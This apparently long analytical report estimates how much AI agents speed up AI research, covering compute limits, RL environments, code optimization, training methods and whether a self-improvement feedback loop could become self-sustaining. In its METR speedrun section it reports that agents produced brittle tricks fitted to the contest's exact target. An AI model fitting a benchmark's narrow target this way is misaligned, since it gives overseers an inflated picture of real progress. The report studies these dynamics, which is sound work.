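In the production function, savings like these raise E instead of L, so a ceiling on the gains from labor doesn't apply to them. In an illustrative calculation with labor at 1.7 and ρ at −0.4, getting 20% more useful tests out of each chip raises the research speedup from 1.29 to 1.42. The number of experiments a company now needs for each improvement that reaches a final model would show whether these savings are happening, but no company has published it.

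### The chips that agents use

AIs that do research also run on chips, which the company could otherwise use for experiments. OpenAI reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use used $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, about twice as much as in September. The median was $2,400. The average was therefore at least about $3,300, since a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 and another 40% used at least $2,400.

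If OpenAI had 2,000 research staff (an invented number), agents would use at least $2.4 billion of AI a year at list prices, or about 5% of its $50 billion compute budget. They would use a larger share of its research compute, because the $50 billion also pays for serving customers. The true cost to OpenAI would be lower, because list prices normally include a margin.

In an illustrative calculation with labor at 1.7, a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the research speedup falls from 1.29 to 1.25 if agents take 5% of the chips meant for experiments, and to 1.13 if they take 20%. At about 35%, the speedup disappears. The median researcher's use of agents rose 62% between September and October. If use kept growing at that rate on a fixed number of chips, the agents' share would go from 5% to 35% in about four months. Growth in use will have to slow well before then unless the agents do much more for each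 dollar or the company adds chips very quickly.

Running an agent on less compute leaves more for experiments, which increases the research speedup even if the agent gets no better at its work. But a company that judges its agents only by how much work they complete will overlook the experiments displaced by the agents' compute use.

### Training runs that take months

Even with plenty of chips, experiments take time. Most of the researchers interviewed said the run time of experiments was the main limit on faster progress. The result of one experiment often determines the next, so a team can't run them all at once.

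Suppose a team runs tests one after another, and each takes two days to code and five days to run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, each test takes five and a half days instead of seven, and the team gets through only 1.27 times as many. Spreading a test over more chips can shorten it up to a point, but leaves fewer chips for other teams. Stopping tests early or making them smaller saves both time and chips.

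The final training run adds a longer delay. Suppose a company spends six months on research for a new model and then three months training it. A research speedup of 1.25 cuts the research to 4.8 months, so the whole cycle takes 7.8 months instead of 9, a speedup of only 1.15. Even if the research were instant, training would still take three months, so the whole cycle could be at most 3 times as fast.

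This calculation is too pessimistic for a large company, where researchers work on the next model while the current one trains. New methods then reach customers three months late, but they can still arrive at a faster rate. The delay is a lasting problem only for work that depends on the finished model, such as testing whether a method still works at full scale.

### What OpenAI's researchers would trade

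The OpenAI survey behind the 40% headcount figure also asked staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people took part.

The two answers together give a rough estimate of a, the weight of labor. If staff would give up either 30% of compute or 40% of headcount to keep the same agents, the two losses should reduce research effort about equally. With ρ at 0, 0.7^(1 − a) then equals 0.6^a, so a is about 0.41. Either loss would cut research effort to 81% of its current level, so the agents must be raising it by a factor of about 1.23. With ρ at −0.4, a is 0.40 and the factor is 1.24. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

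The answers are also evidence against a σ near zero. If labor were useless without more experiments, a team short of chips would not give up 30% of them to keep its agents. Researchers seem to think extra labor can replace some compute, at least at the team level.

But the survey can't reveal how high the ceiling is, because a ρ of 0 and a ρ of −0.4 fit the answers equally well. It also doesn't show how losing compute would affect a whole company. A team that gives up chips might drop its least promising experiments, borrow compute from other teams or use their results. Respondents who had never lost a third of their compute may underestimate the damage. They may also have counted the chips that run the agents as part of their team's compute. If so, they may have offered to give up less.

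OpenAI could learn more from actual changes in compute. When a team's allocation rises or falls for reasons unrelated to its work, the company could compare how many of the team's ideas reach the next model before and after the change. The restrictions on Astra in August 2026 caused a change of this kind, but OpenAI has published only where the chips went, not what research the teams lost or gained.

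### A research speedup for late 2026

A reasonable working figure for the research speedup at the leading companies is 1.25, with a range of 1.1 to 1.6. The low end combines a labor speedup of 1.3 with an a of 0.4, and the high end combines a labor speedup of 2.5 with an a of 0.5 and a ρ of 0. The working figure is close to the value from OpenAI's survey, but the survey is not independent confirmation because it also helped set the labor speedup of 1.7. The working figure is based on the assumption that agents save about as much compute as they use.

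The figure could change quickly even if labor and compute remain hard to substitute for each other. As an illustration, if experiment compute triples while the number of researchers stays the same, labor becomes the scarcer input, and at a ρ of −0.4 the same labor speedup of 1.7 raises research effort by a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.29. If compute growth slows while agents keep improving, a shortage of chips will delay more of their work. A tenfold labor speedup would then raise research effort by a factor of 1.8 to 4.6, depending on which disputed value of ρ is used, so the dispute over ρ would matter much more than it does now.

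## Identifying which kinds of research could restore the pace

A research speedup of 1.25 is an average over very different kinds of work. AI might make code optimization several times as fast but barely speed up the search for better training methods. Once a company's gains from reasoning RL have flattened, the value of the speedup depends on which kinds of work can still produce large gains. The company can build new tasks to train on, make its code faster, improve its training methods, or look for a different approach altogether.

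| Route | Checking a result | Compute for a test | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New RL tasks and environments | Cheap to see that a task works, harder to see that it teaches anything | An RL run, possibly on a smaller model | Large, but each environment covers little |
| Faster training and inference code | Cheap: time the program and compare its output | Small | At most a doubling if code runs at 50% efficiency |
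| Better training methods | Cheap on small models, expensive at full scale | Small to very large | Probably large |
| A new approach | Possibly unclear for years | Unknown in advance | Unknown, possibly very large |

These entries are rough judgments. They fit what Cunningham and colleagues expect, which is that AI will help most with work that is easy to check, such as inference code, and less with architecture, the structure of the network.

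### New tasks and environments for RL

An RL environment is a program in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It might be a copy of a shopping website or a codebase with a known bug. RL training on any one set of tasks has diminishing returns, so a new set can bring new gains even when RL compute no longer grows quickly.

Data may account for more of past progress than the term "algorithmic efficiency" implies. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". This includes both better filtering of pretraining text and the post-training data on which companies spend large sums. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, but that companies might keep expanding the supply of post-training data, partly with AI's help. If Millidge is right, producing that data could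 be AI's most valuable contribution to research after gains from reasoning reinforcement learning flatten.

Environments cost little compared with compute. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that a copy of a website often cost about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. If OpenAI paid that price for 300, the total would be $6 million, about 0.01% of the $50 billion it committed to compute for 2026. AI therefore has to help companies build many more environments, or better ones, because making them cheaper wouldn't help much.

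For coding, AI can already do much of this. The SWE-rebench pipeline starts from 450,000 pull requests and uses a language model to work out how to install and run each project. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the known fix and every failing test passes afterwards, which leaves 21,336 tasks. SWE-smith instead has a model insert bugs into working code and keeps the ones that break a test. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so these pipelines can produce as many tasks as a large developer needs.

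The automatic checks show only that a task works. To find out whether the task makes a model better at anything else, a company has to train a model on it, which takes RL compute. Agents still fail at most of the environment-building tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a model able to learn on the job would not need special training to use Excel or a web browser. Companies pay for environments that provide this training, so he infers that they expect their models to stay poor at picking up new skills. He quotes Millidge's comparison with expert systems, an older kind of AI that used rules written by specialists. Specialists now write examples instead, but people still have to supply each skill.

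Later tests give this premise some support. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game. In November, Epoch AI (2026) published a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

One reply to Patel is that AI can build the environments itself. A company then wouldn't need a model that learns on the job, because it could quickly train for whatever skill was missing. The coding pipelines support this, but in most other fields experts still design the tasks and decide what counts as success. SemiAnalysis describes attempts to have models write the grading criteria, but says AI companies were still mainly buying data made by people. Patel also points out that much of any job depends on knowledge specific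 to one workplace, and that the tasks change from day to day.

Patel's argument is about automating most jobs, though, and research at a single AI company is a much narrower target. The company knows its own code and tools, and it can turn past bugs and experiments into training environments. RL could therefore keep improving AI's help with research even if he is right about the rest of the economy. Most of the improvement would be on tasks that can be checked automatically.

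### Faster code and its ceiling

Code optimization suits AI because a computer can time each version and confirm that the output is still correct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

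Anthropic warns that its 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. Experts have already worked hard on the code for frontier models, so much less room remains there. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key piece of Gemini's training code by 23% in 2025. If, for illustration, that piece took up a twentieth of training time, the whole run would be only about 1% shorter.

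Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which progress of this kind can be a short spurt. One is a low ceiling on the total gain. If code gets 50% of the performance that the hardware allows, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, that speedup would add 4.5 points in total, however quickly AI delivers it. In the earlier examples, flattening reduced progress by between 1.5 and 7 points every year.

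RL code may have more room for improvement than pretraining code. As an illustration, if RL gets half as much useful work out of each chip as pretraining does, as Denain and Wu assume, and a company does equal amounts of computation in each, closing the gap would cut the chip time needed for training by a third. Faster code also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If labor and experiment compute each have a weight of one half, doubling the speed of every experiment raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4. These gains make code worth optimizing early, but a company can get them only once.

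Progress can also stall well below any ceiling if training needs two processes and AI improves only one of them. When the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ might be the efficiency of pretraining and A₂ the efficiency of RL. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. A tenfold gain in A₂ raises A to 0.91, a 1.8-fold improvement. Another tenfold gain raises it only to 0.99, because after the first gain RL accounts for just 9% of the compute. This is Amdahl's law applied to computation instead of working time. Even if AI kept making RL more efficient at the same rate, the company would see little further gain until pretraining improved as well.

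### Better training methods

Training methods include the rule for adjusting a network's weights, the network's structure and the schedule of a training run. No known hardware limit caps their improvement, and researchers can test them on small models with little compute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights, which reduced training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted Muon, so tests on small models can sometimes find methods that work at scale.

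METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost-effectiveness of agents and people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR calculated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates of the effort behind each record.

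METR then gave each agent up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR retested it. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. As an illustration, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a gain of that size equals three to five days of progress.

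Even that gain was only partly useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5 for reorganizing how the program loads data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes were brittle tricks fitted to the contest's exact target.

The agents also spent heavily on compute, which AI companies are short of. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR attributes part of the difference to its own setup, which gave agents constant access to 32 chips. A better setup would lower the cost, but METR doubts it would produce larger gains.

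The horizon is uncertain because it depends on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The size of the gain does not depend on that estimate. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and these newer models might do better. METR also did not test people working with agents, which is how a partly automated company would operate.

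Cunningham and Shetty explain why agents do well at first and then stop. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that can reach only the lower branches. If agents can find a share λ of the remaining improvements and people can find all of them, then:

share still unfound = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here h and a are the search efforts of people and agents, each multiplied by how quickly they find improvements. As an illustration, suppose λ is 0.3 and an agent run finds 90% of what it can reach. The first run finds 27% of all the improvements, and an identical second run adds only 2.7%. If the second run instead used a new model that can reach 40%, it would add about 12%.

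In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a jump, after which people continue at their old rate. A research speedup of 1.25 that lasts for years requires more favorable assumptions. The model leaves out people who work faster with AI's help, so it is too pessimistic for a partly automated company, but it fits a company that only buys more agent time. Flattening would also make the jumps smaller if new models extended the agents' reach by less than before.

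Agents find fewer improvements where others have already searched thoroughly. In March 2026, an agent running on Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%, far more than agents gained on the heavily optimized NanoGPT code. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find less in pretraining, where feedback is slow and expensive, than in elicitation (getting better results from a finished model through prompts and tools).

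A more encouraging result comes from safety research on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Anthropic reports that two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

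That last difficulty may be common. In a 2025 study discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, says that new algorithms have had larger and larger effects as models scaled up. Small tests can therefore miss useful methods, as they might have with training on human feedback.

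The same pattern would make research on training methods less useful if growth in total compute also slowed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality, and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Doubling A to 200 leaves C at 10,000, because the better algorithms need larger training runs to increase capability. In that case, faster research would produce methods that the company could not yet use.

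Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less gloomy explanation. Researchers may have found methods that favor large runs because their companies kept making runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, as university labs already do. That shift would take time, but AI help with small experiments would then be more useful.

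### A new approach

If better methods and new environments are not enough, a company needs something as different from today's training as reasoning RL was from pretraining alone. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but accepts that getting past one might take a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture of all current frontier models. Such an idea is hard to test. An early version may fail because the idea is wrong, it needs more tuning, or the test was too small, and nobody knows beforehand how large a fair test has to be.

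Anthropic argues that AI can drive most progress without such ideas, because they arrive years apart and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. That is probably true of recent years, but it is less reassuring once reasoning reinforcement learning, one of the main things researchers were scaling up, yields smaller gains.

In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) treats AI's usefulness as depending on how the good ideas are distributed. If they are scattered at random, AI doesn't help, because the only way to find them is to test candidates, which takes chips. If good ideas have something in common, AI could learn the pattern and make many tests unnecessary. Nobody knows which description fits new approaches to AI.

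Evidence about AI's judgment is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, acting as judge and given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. All of these decisions arose within an investigation, and such decisions are easier than choosing what to investigate. Agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their most ambitious goals within hours.

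Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. This is a persuasive objection to forecasts in which AI finds the new approach alone, but with partial automation, people can supply the idea while AI speeds up testing. If, for example, such an idea turned up every six years on average, a research speedup of 1.25 would shorten the average wait to 4.8 years and raise the chance of finding one in any given year from 15% to 19%. Forecasters should therefore treat a new approach as a small yearly chance of a large gain, rather than adding it to the expected pace as steady progress.

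### The same average with different results

Suppose that algorithms other than RL contribute 3 ECI points a year after gains from RL flatten, and that half a point of this comes from faster code. The contribution rises to 3.75 points if AI either makes all of this research 1.25 times as fast or makes code optimization 2.5 times as fast and helps with nothing else.

The two cases look the same at first, but if the code started at 50% efficiency, it can contribute only 4.5 more points. A company that speeds up only code optimization uses these up in 3.6 years, after which its algorithms contribute 2.5 points a year, less than before AI helped. A company that speeds up everything equally can keep improving its code for about seven years and makes faster progress elsewhere throughout. These numbers are illustrative.

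A forecaster can't use a published research speedup to distinguish between these companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which types of algorithm get the biggest boost from AI. Developers could do this by dividing each model's efficiency gains among data, code and training methods, and estimating how much of each gain depended on AI. If most of AI's contribution is faster code, a forecaster should expect the speedup to shrink within a few years, even if the agents keep getting better.

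## Testing whether the speedup compounds or fades

A fixed research speedup of 1.25 gives a company less extra progress each year, because its researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. But better models may raise the speedup. The company will stay ahead of its old pace if the speedup rises faster than the remaining ideas get harder.

### What a single lasting speedup does

Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general. Applied to AI, it is:

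dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. λ sets how much adding effort helps right away, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ ÷ A^β. Extra effort raises this rate immediately, and each gain in efficiency then lowers it. The two effects balance when efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

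Suppose λ and β are both 1 and research effort triples every year, so efficiency triples too. AI then doubles research effort once and never improves again. Efficiency rises fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. Its growth then settles back to tripling every year, with efficiency twice as high as it would have been, a lead of 7.6 months. A research speedup of 1.25 gives a final lead of only 2.4 months.

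The size of the lead depends on r, but the time it takes to build up depends on β. If λ and β are both 0.3, r is still 1 and doubling research effort still eventually produces a lead of 7.6 months. But efficiency takes about two years to gain half of its final advantage, instead of six months. For several years, a fading boost can therefore look like a permanently faster pace, especially in noisy data.

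The speedup has to keep growing for the pace to stay 1.25 times as fast. In an illustrative calculation with r at 1 and outside inputs tripling every year, it would have to rise by 32% a year, from 1.25 now to about 1.6 in one year and 2.2 in two. To keep the pace doubled, it would have to triple every year. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large the speedup is today and how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort.

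### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop:

G = r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per log unit of efficiency)

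A log unit is a rise by a factor of about 2.7. If G is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.5% gain after one pass through the loop. If G is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even with fixed staff and chips.

The Jones equation gives the same condition. If staff and chips are fixed and improvements in AI raise research effort in proportion to A^h, where h is the product of the last two terms in the formula for G, then the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λh − β). This rate rises with A only if λh > β, or equivalently r × h > 1.

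Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a log unit of effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points. G then reaches 1 if each point adds 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. For example, the loop would be self-sustaining if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Equivalently, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to double research effort.

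To estimate the actual figure, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 and spread it over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no clear speedup at the start of that period. The gain is then about 9% per point, which gives a G of 0.56.

### How uncertain the comparison is

In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The fourfold gain is probably much too high. It also measures how much more people get done, while the formula requires the gain in research effort after allowing for limited experiment compute. If research sped up by a factor of 1.25 over the same 16 points, the gain would be only 1.4% per point, and G would be 0.09. The two figures are also for different models, since the staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview and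 the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If research inputs triple each year, the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect give these thresholds (illustrative arithmetic):

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
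| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold progress, 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much companies spend on it and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

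They also outline a way to estimate AI's contribution without relying on staff opinions. Older estimates of the tradeoff between training and inference imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI. If a company spends its money efficiently, the value of that extra AI depends on the share of its research budget that goes to running AI. If that share is 10%, for example, one point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and G is 0.1 to 0.2. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI.

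This method suggests a much weaker loop than the fourfold gain does. Its main weakness is that it assumes companies spend efficiently. Use of agents has been growing so fast that companies may still be spending far less on them than would pay off. The tradeoff estimates also date from 2023 and combine studies of different models and tasks.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose research effort rose to 1.3 times its starting level over the first eight points and to four times its starting level over the next eight. The average would still be 9% per point, but the latest models would be adding about 14% per point, just short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also say that gains from newer systems are probably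 approaching the threshold.

Dwarkesh Patel now expects a sudden rise. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he compares AI research with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but have recently solved a famous open problem. He thinks persistence and easy gains matter in both fields. The comparison fits code optimization better than the choice of research directions, because a computer can check optimized code as quickly as a formal proof.

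METR's review of Anthropic offers some evidence against an early fade. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the review. Anthropic also redacted much of the key evidence, so outsiders can't check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but development could still speed up further.

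Companies could measure the gain per point by randomly giving some researchers an older model and others a newer one. This would be easier than comparing AI with no AI, because nobody would have to give up AI. A trial probably couldn't distinguish between models one point apart. With models five points apart, the newer one would raise research effort by about 7% if each point adds 1.4%, raise it by about 50% if each adds 9%, and slightly more than double it at the threshold (illustrative arithmetic).

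### What a loop below the threshold does

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still makes progress faster, provided that staff and chips keep growing. Growth in these outside inputs improves algorithms, which improves AI, which adds to research effort. The second round adds G times as much growth as the first, the third adds G² times as much, and so on. The total is:

1 + G + G² + G³ + … = 1/(1 − G)

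The table applies this to different research speedups gained over the same 16 ECI points, with r at 1. The figures are illustrative.

| Research speedup over 16 points | G | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2.3 |

A twelvefold speedup over 16 points would bring G to about 1. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October 2026, but they were using stronger models than Opus 4.8, so the gain came over more than 16 points. Even if it were accurate, it would give a lower G.

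Progress approaches the faster pace slowly. In the fourfold case, with staff and chips tripling each year and λ and β at 1, progress gains half of the extra pace after about 13 months and 90% after almost three years. If λ and β are both 0.3, those times become about three and a half years and nine years. G may well change over such a long time, so the final column is a better guide to the direction of the loop's effect than to the pace in a particular year.

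Slower growth in outside inputs can easily cancel the gain from feedback. In the twofold case, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises 4.6-fold a year if staff and chips triple each year. If they only double, efficiency rises 2.6-fold a year, which is slower than the threefold rise at a company that triples its inputs without feedback. If staff and chips stopped growing, feedback would only slow the decline in the pace of progress. With λ and β at 1, that pace would fall to 56% of its starting level after a year, compared with 48% without feedback. These figures are illustrative.

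The multiplier covers growth in the staff and chips used for research. Growth in training compute adds to it, because a larger training run produces a model that is more useful to researchers. If training compute triples each year as well, the eventual pace in the twofold case is 1.8 times the pace without feedback, instead of 1.4 times.

The feedback loop also amplifies losses. If flattening takes away 3 ECI points a year, AI helps researchers less than it would have, so algorithms improve more slowly. In an illustrative calculation with G at 0.28, the eventual loss is 3/(1 − 0.28), or about 4.2 points a year. A forecast that counts the gains from feedback but not this extra loss will overstate how well partial automation offsets the flattening.

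### The case for a much weaker loop

In a September 2026 essay, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a G of 0.1 to 0.2. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Their formula gives a G in Naam's range if it uses a research speedup of 1.3 to 1.6 instead of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The difference between the two estimates is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about how much AI helps research.

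Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from ECI scores, he estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach that success rate on tasks that take a person about four hours. This 16-fold gap suggests that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is for research.

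A constant gap would not make the loop weak, though, because G depends on how much AI's help grows with each ECI point. If agents could always handle research tasks one-sixteenth as long as the scores predict, that length would still double whenever the predicted length doubled. Naam's observation that July's results were about the same as the seven-month average is better evidence of a weak loop. But OpenAI's later figures show that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, although a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the increase.

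Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up from October 2026, adds that running many agents in parallel speeds up work much more than it helps solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the benefit of extra agents on hard problems often shrinks very quickly and may stop. If research works the same way, a company that uses more efficient models to run more copies would gain little from the extra copies, and λ would be low. Naam says the experimental data are limited and that better ways to divide up problems could change the result.

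According to METR's note, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. None of the loops in the table would qualify. The title of his essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, better describes a loop in which each round returns only part of the gain from the last.

### Estimates of r and full automation

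The debate about full automation mostly concerns r, because the condition is simpler in that case. If AI does all of the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research labor that the same chips can supply. If labor is also the only input to research, G equals r, and progress keeps accelerating whenever r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that uses historical data from three subfields of AI research and finds central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

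These values of r do not imply acceleration under partial automation. For example, if a research speedup of 1.25 came over 16 ECI points, an r between 1.2 and 1.9 gives a G of only 0.11 to 0.17. Even full automation might not produce acceleration if research also needs experiments. If labor and experiment compute each have a weight of one half and the supply of chips is fixed, G is half of r, or 0.6 to 0.95. How well labor can replace experiment compute is still in dispute, and this example uses an intermediate assumption.

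The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a less favorable conclusion in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the Jones equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but r can still be above 1 if λ is larger than β.

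Different papers also use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A when AI supplies all research labor. His r and the ratio λ/β exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values aren't interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

Between partial and full automation, AI takes over more tasks as it improves. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied this case in a 2026 working paper. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that progress could in principle become explosive even while some tasks remain hard to automate, if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow research, so the result shows only that partly manual research could cross the threshold.

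Flattening would probably slow this expansion of AI's role unless each ECI point started to add more to research effort. Suppose each point adds 4.4%, as it would with a twofold speedup over 16 points. AI's contribution would then nearly double research effort every year if the ECI rose 15 points a year, but would raise it by only about 54% if the ECI rose 10 points a year.

### Revenue that buys compute

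Better AI also brings in more money, and a company can spend that money on chips. Davidson and his coauthors include this in their model, where several loops can be self-sustaining together even if each is too weak alone. Cunningham and colleagues apply their framework to AI companies and find that progress accelerates when three terms add up to more than 1:

- the research loop, G;
- the effect of revenue on capability, through training compute and data;
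- the effect of revenue on research, through chips for experiments and for running agents.

They don't estimate the sum, but an illustrative calculation shows how much revenue could matter. Suppose that revenue triples while the ECI rises 15 points, that better AI causes all of the revenue growth, and that chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue. The effect through training compute is then about 0.48, even before counting data. If chips have half the weight in research, the third term is about 0.24. Adding both to a research loop of 0.28 gives a total of about 1.

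If better AI causes only half of the revenue growth, the total falls to 0.64. Companies can also raise revenue by hiring sales staff, entering new markets or reaching customers who had not yet tried AI. Nobody has separated these effects well. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get much of their money from investors, so spending depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

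Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company grew faster than before.

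Money also can't always buy chips or power quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If every AI company tries to expand at once, some of the extra revenue will go to higher chip prices instead of more chips.

Forecasts usually assume that compute will keep growing at its recent rate, which already includes chips that companies bought with revenue from earlier models. Adding the revenue loop to that assumption would count those chips twice. A forecaster who includes the loop should treat only the compute that companies would have bought without that revenue as outside growth.

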